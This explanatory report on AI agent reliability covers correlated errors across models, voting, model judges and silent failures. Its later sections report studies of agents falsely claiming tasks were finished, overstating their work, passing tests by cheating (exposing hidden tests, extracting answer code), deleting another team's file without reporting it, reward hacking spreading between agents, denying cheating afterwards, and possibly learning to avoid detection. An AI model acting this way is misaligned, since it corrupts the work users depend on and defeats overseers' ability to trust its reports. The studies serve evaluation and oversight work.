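The scales also make reliability's lag behind accuracy look much bigger than it is. Claude 3 Haiku's overall reliability score was already 0.69, largely because even weak agents score highly on robustness. An agent that solves few tasks has little accuracy to lose when conditions change, and Haiku scored 0.98 for robustness on τ-bench. From Haiku to the top-ranked agent, accuracy rose by about 70% of the gap to a perfect score and reliability by about 58%, so reliability still lags on this comparison.

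Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability, because high capability ensures reliability only in an agent that never fails, and agents well short of that point can have the same accuracy but behave very differently. Their results support this. Four agents answered between 31% and 34% of GAIA's questions correctly, but their reliability scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.79. Another agent had an accuracy of only 26% but a reliability score of 0.82. GPT-5.5 has a lower reliability score, 0.79, with an accuracy of 63%, according to Princeton's *Agent* page.

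The evidence is thinnest on τ-bench, where each agent attempted only 26 tasks. The published scores also imply three attempts at each task, although the paper describes five. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes out of 78, but no whole number of successes out of 130. The consistency scores similarly imply that GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven, and a difference of one task can easily be luck.

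Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each test, and they acknowledge that another could give different results. They also set the randomness to zero, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be with the settings that maximise accuracy. The rankings also differ between the two tests. GPT-5.5 ranks second of the 15 agents for reliability on τ-bench but eighth on GAIA, so a firm choosing an agent would learn more from running its own tasks several times than from the overall ranking.

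## Failures shared between models and copies

An agent that fails a task will often fail it again on a second attempt, so a firm might try other agents instead. Engineers have long used redundancy to make reliable systems out of unreliable parts. An aircraft may carry three computers that do the same calculation, so that if one goes wrong, the other two override it. How much redundancy helps depends on whether the parts fail independently.

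### Three voters

Suppose three agents each get 80% of tasks right, and the firm accepts whatever answer at least two of them give. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time:

majority of three = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Now suppose that all three agents fail the same one task in ten, perhaps because the instructions are misleading. To average 80%, each agent must get about 89% of the remaining tasks right. The majority is right on 97% of those, or 87% of all tasks. Adding more agents can't raise the success rate above 90%, because every agent gets the other tenth wrong.

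| Number of voters | Independent errors | One task in ten defeats everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |

Shared failures also make agreement between agents weaker evidence that an answer is right. On a yes-or-no question, three agents with independent errors would be wrong in 1.5% of the cases where they all agreed. If there is one question in ten that all three get wrong, that rises to 14%.

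Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states that if every model fails on the same tasks, a share β of the total, no method of choosing among their answers can succeed on more than 1 − β of the tasks. This general limit applies to both voting and routing, in which software sends each task to the model that seems most likely to succeed.

Researchers more often report the average correlation between pairs of models, but this number doesn't determine β. In the example above, the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.44. If the correlation were the same but difficulty varied as in the beta-binomial model, a majority of three would be right 82% of the time instead of 87%.

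*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an extreme case of correlation between trading signals produced by language models. Three signals had a correlation of 0.96, and their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as a single signal. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the versions vote on each result. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran each version on a million random test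 cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently. The students had not copied each other, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, more than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders.

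Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

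Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per program to 131 per group of three. A single very bad program accounted for more than half of the 387, and without it the average would have been about 173. Voting was good at removing one program's unusual faults but did much less about the mistake that many programs shared. The share with no failures rose only from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups of three.

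*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a broader test, in which 12 models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the success rate from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the solutions came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain. Changing the model made much more difference than changing the prompt or the programming language.

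A firm can't easily prove that its agents are different enough to fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need. As with the 99% horizons described earlier, measuring rare failures takes an enormous number of tests, and joint failures are even rarer than individual ones.

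### How often models make the same mistake

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) instead measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

The data come from two public leaderboards. On the first, which covered 71 models, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the second, which covered 349 models and usually gave ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, the fitted trend implies that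 two models from different companies, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, would agree on about 74% of their shared errors. On the second, moving both models from average accuracy to one standard deviation above it raises agreement only from about 40% to 45%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure:

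similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Goel and colleagues measured how much models agree beyond chance, meaning beyond the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. Their measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice. Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even though the researchers compared each model only with models from other developers. Harder questions explained little of the rise.

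Mistakes in the answer keys might explain some of the shared errors, since two good models can both give the right answer and be marked wrong. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors. The models in both papers are also well out of date, and multiple-choice questions are quite unlike agents' work.

Research from 2026 shows that newer models still share many errors, though it provides weaker evidence about whether the overlap is still growing. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

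Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics, and all of them failed on 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on 2.3%. On hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on five out of 63. These counts are small, and grading mistakes may have inflated the mathematics result, because every model appears to fail if the grading program can't recognise a correct answer. The best model scored only 83.6%, which seems too low for 2026 models on school-level competition problems.

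Multiple-choice tests probably understate how often all the available agents fail together, because when dozens of models choose from a short list, some will be right by luck. An agent repairing software or handling a refund has no such list. For each of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options from 79 such questions and asked for written answers, every model failed the same ten.

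Using different models can still help if they are about equally good. Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models of mixed ability. The majority did worse than the group's best member, by an average of 10 percentage points on the harder test, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Among models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from the same model. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that, on competition mathematics, varying the prompt was a poor substitute for varying the model.

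### When one model grades another

Many developers use a language model to grade other models' work because human grading is slow and expensive. Shared errors bias these grades. If the grading model would give the same wrong answer itself, it will mark that answer as correct and the right answer as wrong.

Kim and colleagues measured this by scoring models against a judge's own answers instead of the official ones. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate models. Goel and colleagues found the same kind of favouritism in judges that marked free-text answers. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 67%, although Llama was 10 points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to get higher marks, even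 after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

A panel of judges doesn't remove the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors on the main dataset was 0.39. The formula from the previous section for the value of correlated attempts also works for voters:

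9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones, and at that correlation no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 2.6. On one dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On the other two, the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

Kohli's test is hard for judges because it used sentences that people also disagree about and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. People's errors were also correlated, but less than the judges' were. By the same measure, people had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes across the three datasets.

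Would choosing a checker from a different company solve this? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

shared acceptance = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, both accept the same false claim in 1% of cases when their errors are independent, and in 3.7% of cases when ρ is 0.3.

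Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of open-weight models, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose slightly. This is because two inaccurate models will often be wrong together even if their errors are unrelated. When a firm chooses a checker, its accuracy therefore matters at least as much as who made it.

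A firm that has AI agents vote on payments may want to require approval from every agent, rather than a simple majority, if wrongly approving a payment costs far more than wrongly holding one back. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 models on four tasks to choose such rules, and found that accounting for shared errors can change which rule is best. In its model, shared errors also leave some risk of a wrong decision however large the committee is.

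### A million steps without an error

The best evidence for voting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, so a model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves has practically no chance of finishing.

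Their system, MAKER, gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model. Each call received only the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then used the new position in the call for the next move. It completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

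If each vote is right with probability p, votes are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of completing s steps with a required lead of k votes is

success rate = (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)

If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing the million moves, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle would need only a few more votes per move.

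This works because the system corrects each mistake before the next step builds on it. The short prompts also avoid the long histories that made models less accurate in Sinha and colleagues' experiments. Voting on two complete million-move solutions would be useless because both would almost certainly contain errors.

The errors also had to be nearly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. That sample was too small to rule out some correlation, and one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting, which suggests there was some. MAKER reduced the problem by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. If the model had been more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one on just one of the million moves,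 extra votes would probably have confirmed the mistake.

Most delegated work lacks at least one of the conditions that made this possible:

- **The plan came with the task.** Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. In most research and software projects, working out what to do is a large part of the job.
- **Each step needed very little information.** The position of the disks was all that mattered, whereas a programmer fixing a fault may need to understand code in many files.
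- **Answers were easy to compare.** Two calls that chose the same move gave identical answers. Two good replies to a customer may have hardly a word in common, so the software can't simply count votes.
- **Wrong votes did nothing.** The system could discard a bad move before making it. Agents can vote on whether to send a payment, but they can't each send it and compare the results.

Entering invoices suits this kind of voting better than most work does. An agent can read the total several times and compare the numbers, which would catch an occasional misread digit but not a layout that leads every reading to the wrong line. Meyerson and colleagues recognise most of these limits, and acknowledge that a short computer program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. They also report promising early results with agents that divide up multiplication problems for themselves. The experiment shows that voting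 can make execution extremely reliable once somebody has broken a job into small, checkable steps, but for many jobs breaking it down is the hard part.

### The spread of daily failures

Correlation can also make an agent's results much less predictable from day to day, even if its average success rate is excellent. Suppose a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a day and it completes 99% of them. It will fail 100 tasks on an average day. If n is the number of tasks, f the failure rate and ρ the correlation between two tasks on the same day, the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is

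standard deviation = √(n f (1 − f) (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

This is the variance formula for correlated voters in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), rewritten to count failures. The standard deviation of the number of failures is about 10 if the tasks are independent, but rises to about 100 with a correlation of only 0.01.

With a correlation of 0.01, when one task fails, the chance that another given task fails on the same day rises from 1% to about 2%. This effect is small for any one pair of tasks, but 10,000 tasks form almost 50 million pairs, so the effects add up.

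The formula doesn't show how often bad days occur or how bad they are. If the daily failure rate follows a beta distribution, half the days have fewer than about 70 failures, one day in 20 has more than 300, and one in 100 has more than 460. Alternatively, 99 days out of 100 could have about 90 failures each and the other about 1,090. Both patterns have the same average and nearly the same standard deviation, but the second would be much harder to staff for.

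The company can learn little about either pattern from a single day's trial. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 tasks on one day provide about as much information about the long-run failure rate as 99 independent tasks. Running 100 tasks on each of 100 different days would be a much better test.

Many tasks can fail together when agents rely on the same model, tool or document. An update from the developer may change how the model handles a particular kind of request. A tool that all the copies use may start returning wrong values, and Kraishan found that agents often fail to notice these if they look plausible. Or a company may leave an outdated refund policy in the folder its agents consult, so they make the same wrong decision for every customer the policy covers.

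Anthropic described a fault of this kind in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). In August 2025, its systems began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how the company shared work between servers raised that to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages from the same person were likely to go to the same server, so the poor answers were concentrated among certain users.

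Keeping a second developer's model in reserve would protect a company against a fault like this, even if the same tasks are difficult for both models. It wouldn't help with the outdated refund policy, because both models would read the same document. Knight and Leveson give a similar example from aviation, a crash in which one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Correlated decisions can also affect people who deal with many companies. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, but anyone the models underrated in the same way had little chance of getting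 an interview with any employer.

Companies can limit the damage from some shared causes of failure by introducing changes gradually. If an update makes an agent fail an extra 10% of its tasks, giving the new version all 10,000 tasks on the first day causes 1,000 additional failures. Giving it 5% of the tasks and leaving the rest to the old version causes 50, if someone notices them before the company switches fully to the new version.

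## Errors that look like success

Introducing an update gradually limits the damage only if somebody notices the new failures. Failures are easy to notice when the agent crashes, returns an error or produces nothing. Firms usually count these events and the jobs marked as complete, and may also run automatic tests on the output. Four kinds of silent error get past these checks.

| What went wrong | What the user sees | Why ordinary monitoring misses it |
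|---|---|---|
| The agent says it finished, but it didn't | A confident closing message | The job counts as complete because the agent reported it as complete |
| The work passes the tests but isn't usable | A passed test | The tests cover only part of what the user needs |
| The agent passed the test by cheating | A passed test, often with a high score | The agent exploited the check itself |
| The work contains a wrong fact, a wrong figure or a deletion | A complete, tidy document | Nothing crashes, and finding the mistake takes the original or a second source |

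### Claiming to have finished

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' closing messages with the records they were supposed to change. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents that explicitly declare when they are done claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Some had read the records, changed nothing and reported that the job was complete. False claims were more common on easy tasks, where agents declared success after very little exploration.

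Asking a second model to read the transcript doesn't reliably catch these errors. The AI judges in the study treated a confident closing message or a long series of actions as evidence of success, and these failures tend to include both. Comparing the records with the correct final state works, but on a real job someone has to know that state first.

Agents also overstate how much of a job they did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested six frontier models on review work. When an agent delegated parts of a review and left it incomplete, its final report didn't disclose the gap in 83–100% of runs, depending on the model. Agents that covered more of the material still overclaimed. This may be because training rewards reports that look successful, whether or not the agent did the work. OpenAI has blamed this kind of grading for false claims its o3 model made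 about its own actions.

### Passing the tests with unusable work

Software tests check whether code gives the right results. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also want code that other people can read and extend. *METR's Research Update* (2025) measured the difference between these two standards using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. METR chose 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent attempted each task without seeing the original developer's tests, and METR then ran those tests on its code.

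The code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 points. METR reviewed 15 attempts by hand, including four that had passed, and judged none of them fit to merge into the project as they stood. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't correctly do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to repair each attempt, and 26 minutes for each of the four that had passed, or about a third of the time the original work took.

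Only four attempts passed, and none of them was usable. By the calculation used earlier for unbroken runs of success, that result is compatible with a true usable rate as high as 53%. METR's own staff reviewed the attempts and made the time estimates, which they describe as very rough.

METR (2026) published a larger study in March, this time with real maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of real problems from open-source software. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had once accepted, and they didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human changes, so some of their rejections reflect taste or chance. To adjust for this, METR divided the agents' approval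 rates by 68%.

Even so, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The success rate was 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the automatic score. Without the adjustment, roughly 56% of attempts passed the tests and 21% were acceptable to the maintainers, a gap of 35 points. Some of the rejected changes were only badly written, but others broke something else in the project or failed to fix the original problem.

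METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault in all four passing attempts in the earlier study, which made the comparison easier for the agents. But the agents had only one attempt, while developers usually get comments and revise their work. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the code quality problems.

METR also recalculated the models' time horizons on these tasks.

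| Model | 50% horizon by automatic tests | 50% horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

The horizons fall so far because success declines only gradually with task length. A stricter standard lowers the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a much shorter task. METR is confident that automatic scoring greatly overstates these horizons, but the individual figures are rough because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. A 50% approval rate is also a demanding standard when changes written by people are approved only 68% of the time. This evidence does not justify dividing METR's main horizons by six.

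Some faults would also get past a hurried reviewer. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 recorded runs of seven agent systems and confirmed 170 silent failures, about one for every six runs, in which code passed its tests despite a security problem. The tasks came from collections focused on security, so the rate in ordinary programming is probably lower.

Tests can also reject valid fixes, as OpenAI points out, if they were written to confirm one particular fix. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. When the maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 of the problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

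### Passing the tests by cheating

An agent can also pass by exploiting a flaw in the test or by breaking the rules of the task. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it did both kinds of thing. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success, which is the figure that pass marks alone would give. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

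*Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

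| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small differences could easily be, because the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A score of 4% could also come from a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

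These rates probably overstate how often agents would cheat on ordinary jobs. Gray Swan chose the scenarios to measure cheating, so although it describes the tasks as ordinary, they presumably offer more tempting shortcuts than most work does. If one job in 50 offered such a shortcut, Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on about 1.3% of jobs and GPT-6.2 Astra on less than 0.02%. Nobody knows what share of jobs actually offer one, and it must vary a great deal between an invoice and a large software project.

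The same models can also cheat far more or less often depending on the circumstances. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six frontier models, with about 20,000 agents in total. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. Cheating could therefore spread among a firm's agents if they share a record of past work, which would make it a correlated failure as well as a silent one.

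Agents sometimes cheat on tests in ways they couldn't at work. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent finds information that it wouldn't have in the setting the test imitates. In METR's 2025 study, for example, Claude sometimes found the human developer's solution online, and METR excluded those runs. Solution contamination inflates test scores but is weak evidence of how the agent will behave with users, because a firm with a new problem has no published solution for the agent to find.

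Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, meaning cheating of this kind. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many jobs they came from. They also leave out any cheating that users didn't notice.

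Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked in its tests of hacking ability had tried to cheat at least sometimes. When AISI asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

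Reading the full record of an agent's actions works better than checking only the result, which is all most users see. *METR's Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring of each step could have caught every case.

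### Damage inside a finished document

A document can also come back looking complete with some of its contents wrong. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how this damage builds up when nobody checks the work between edits. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and wrote pairs of editing tasks in which the second reverses the first. For example, a model splits an organisation's ledger into a separate file for each spending category. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A model that makes no mistakes restores the original, so a program can measure the damage without a person supplying the right answer.

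Each run had ten such pairs, or 20 edits. The documents were short, about 3,000 to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and each came with some related files that the model didn't need. The table shows how much of the original survived for five of the 19 models. The last column counts runs in which at least one pair of edits lowered the score by ten points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large error |
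|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 87% | 81% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 80% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 79% | 72% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 62% | 48% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 19% | 15% | 96% |

The three best models lost an average of 25% on a score that gives more weight to important content, so the loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. In a recipe, for instance, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, while rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower it at all.

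Large errors accounted for about 80% of the damage. A model would typically complete several pairs of edits almost perfectly and then lose 10 to 30 points in a single pair. A user who spot-checks a few edits may therefore find nothing wrong and assume the rest are fine. An AI checker would have been a poor substitute for the scoring program, because when GPT-5.4 rated the similarity of the documents, its ratings captured at most a quarter of the variation in the program's scores.

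Early results were also a poor guide to later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, but after 20, Kimi K2.5 had preserved 64% of the content and GPT-5 only 48%. The damage slowed as the runs went on, possibly because the tasks repeated and the most fragile parts of each document were already damaged. GPT-5.4 preserved 72% after 20 edits, but would have preserved only 56% if it had kept losing content at its initial rate. In a run of 100 edits, the surviving share fell to 59% and was still declining.

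Laban and colleagues found that after 20 edits, GPT-5.4 had preserved 91% of the content of 1,000-token documents but only 60% of 10,000-token ones. Removing files it didn't need raised its result on the standard documents from 72% to 78%. Giving it tools for running code and editing files lowered the result to 68%, though the harness was basic and a better one might have helped. The type of document mattered more than any of these conditions. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved practically everything, but Gemini 3.1 Pro kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

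People rarely let a model make twenty edits without checking the document, and newer models have replaced all of those tested. The study is most relevant to files that agents update repeatedly, such as a customer database or a set of accounts, where the last correct version may be many edits back.

Wrong data can also enter through a tool. Kraishan found that agents often miss a plausible wrong value, and *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found the same in newer models. When tools returned faulty data without an error message, three frontier models asked for a count gave a wrong one in 59–89% of runs, with GPT-5.6 Sol doing worst. Telling the models to check the count cut wrong answers to 4.5%, but their accuracy when the tools worked properly fell from 92% to 20%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer. When a separate program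 checked the data instead, at most 1.4% of answers were wrong, and accuracy was 98% when the tools worked properly.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that Wu ran with about 40 scheduled jobs and protected with more than 4,000 software tests and 827 other checks. Sometimes a job failed and the language model turned the error into a fluent, plausible message to the user. Wu discovered about 70% of the silent failures by looking at what the system had sent, while most of the tests and checks passed. This is one person's system, and the 70% figure can't include failures that Wu never found.

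### Why the silent share can rise

A better agent fails less often, but a larger share of its failures may be silent. This happens whenever visible failures fall faster than silent ones.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | 200 | 40 |
| Silent failures | 100 | 60 |
| Silent share of all failures | 33% | 60% |
| Chance that an invoice that looks finished is wrong | 12.5% | 6.3% |

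The new agent is better in every way that matters directly to the firm, but staff who see 40 failures a week instead of 200 may become less careful. If they used to check every finished invoice and now check one in five, 48 wrong invoices a week will get through where none did before, assuming that a check always finds the error.

Visible failures are likely to decline faster than silent ones. Developers can fix a crash more easily than a mistake nobody has reported. Training against automatic scores also rewards any output that passes, so it tends to remove the failures that the scoring program detects and leave the others.

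METR's maintainer study provides the clearest evidence that the share of failures that tests miss has grown. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, so the failures that tests caught fell by about half, from roughly 65 to 32. Even if the maintainers had rejected all 30 of the older model's passing changes, they would have had to approve about 77% of the newer model's to keep the share of missed failures from rising. They approved 68% of human changes and a smaller percentage of AI ones, so that share must have risen. Many of the missed failures were faults of style, however, and a reviewer could see them. METR also found weak signs that the gap between the tests and the maintainers' decisions was widening over time, but they disappeared when it counted only the best model at each date.

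Laban and colleagues found a similar shift in the kind of damage. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while frontier models mostly kept it but introduced errors. A missing page is usually easier to notice than a wrong figure, though the researchers didn't test whether users notice either kind of damage.

Other evidence contradicts this or shows no clear trend. On Gray Swan's test, cheating fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. In the Princeton study, newer models broke fewer rules but were no better at flagging their likely failures on GAIA.

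A falling cheating rate shows that silent errors of that kind are becoming rarer, but they may not be a shrinking share of all failures. None of these studies tracked both visible and silent failures across several generations of models on the same everyday work. Detection results also get harder to interpret as models improve. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could catch it. METR also warned that a much cleaner record in a later model might mean that the model had learned to avoid detection.

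## Rare failures that do great harm

Both silent and visible failures vary greatly in the harm they do. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Rabanser and colleagues told the US government that ordinary accuracy scores can't distinguish a mostly safe agent from one whose rare failures cause irreversible harm.

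### Expected loss

Nuclear engineers split risk into how likely a failure is and how much harm it does. Multiplying the two for each kind of failure and adding up the results gives the expected loss, the average cost of failures per job over the long run:

expected loss = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

Here p is the chance of one kind of failure on a single job, and h is the harm that failure does. The table uses invented figures for an agent that enters invoices and succeeds 94% of the time.

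| Kind of failure | Chance per job | Cost | Expected loss per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | 5% | $5 | $0.25 |
| Wrong amount | 1% | $50 | $0.50 |
| Deleted accounts database | 1 in 500,000 | $1,000,000 | $2.00 |

The rare failure accounts for $2.00 of the $2.75 expected loss per job, nearly three quarters. If the developer halved the two common kinds of failure, the success rate would rise to 97%, but the expected loss would fall by only 14%. An agent with twice as many common failures but no permission to delete the database would succeed only 88% of the time, but its expected loss would be $1.50 per job. On these figures, the firm should prefer this second agent despite its lower success rate.

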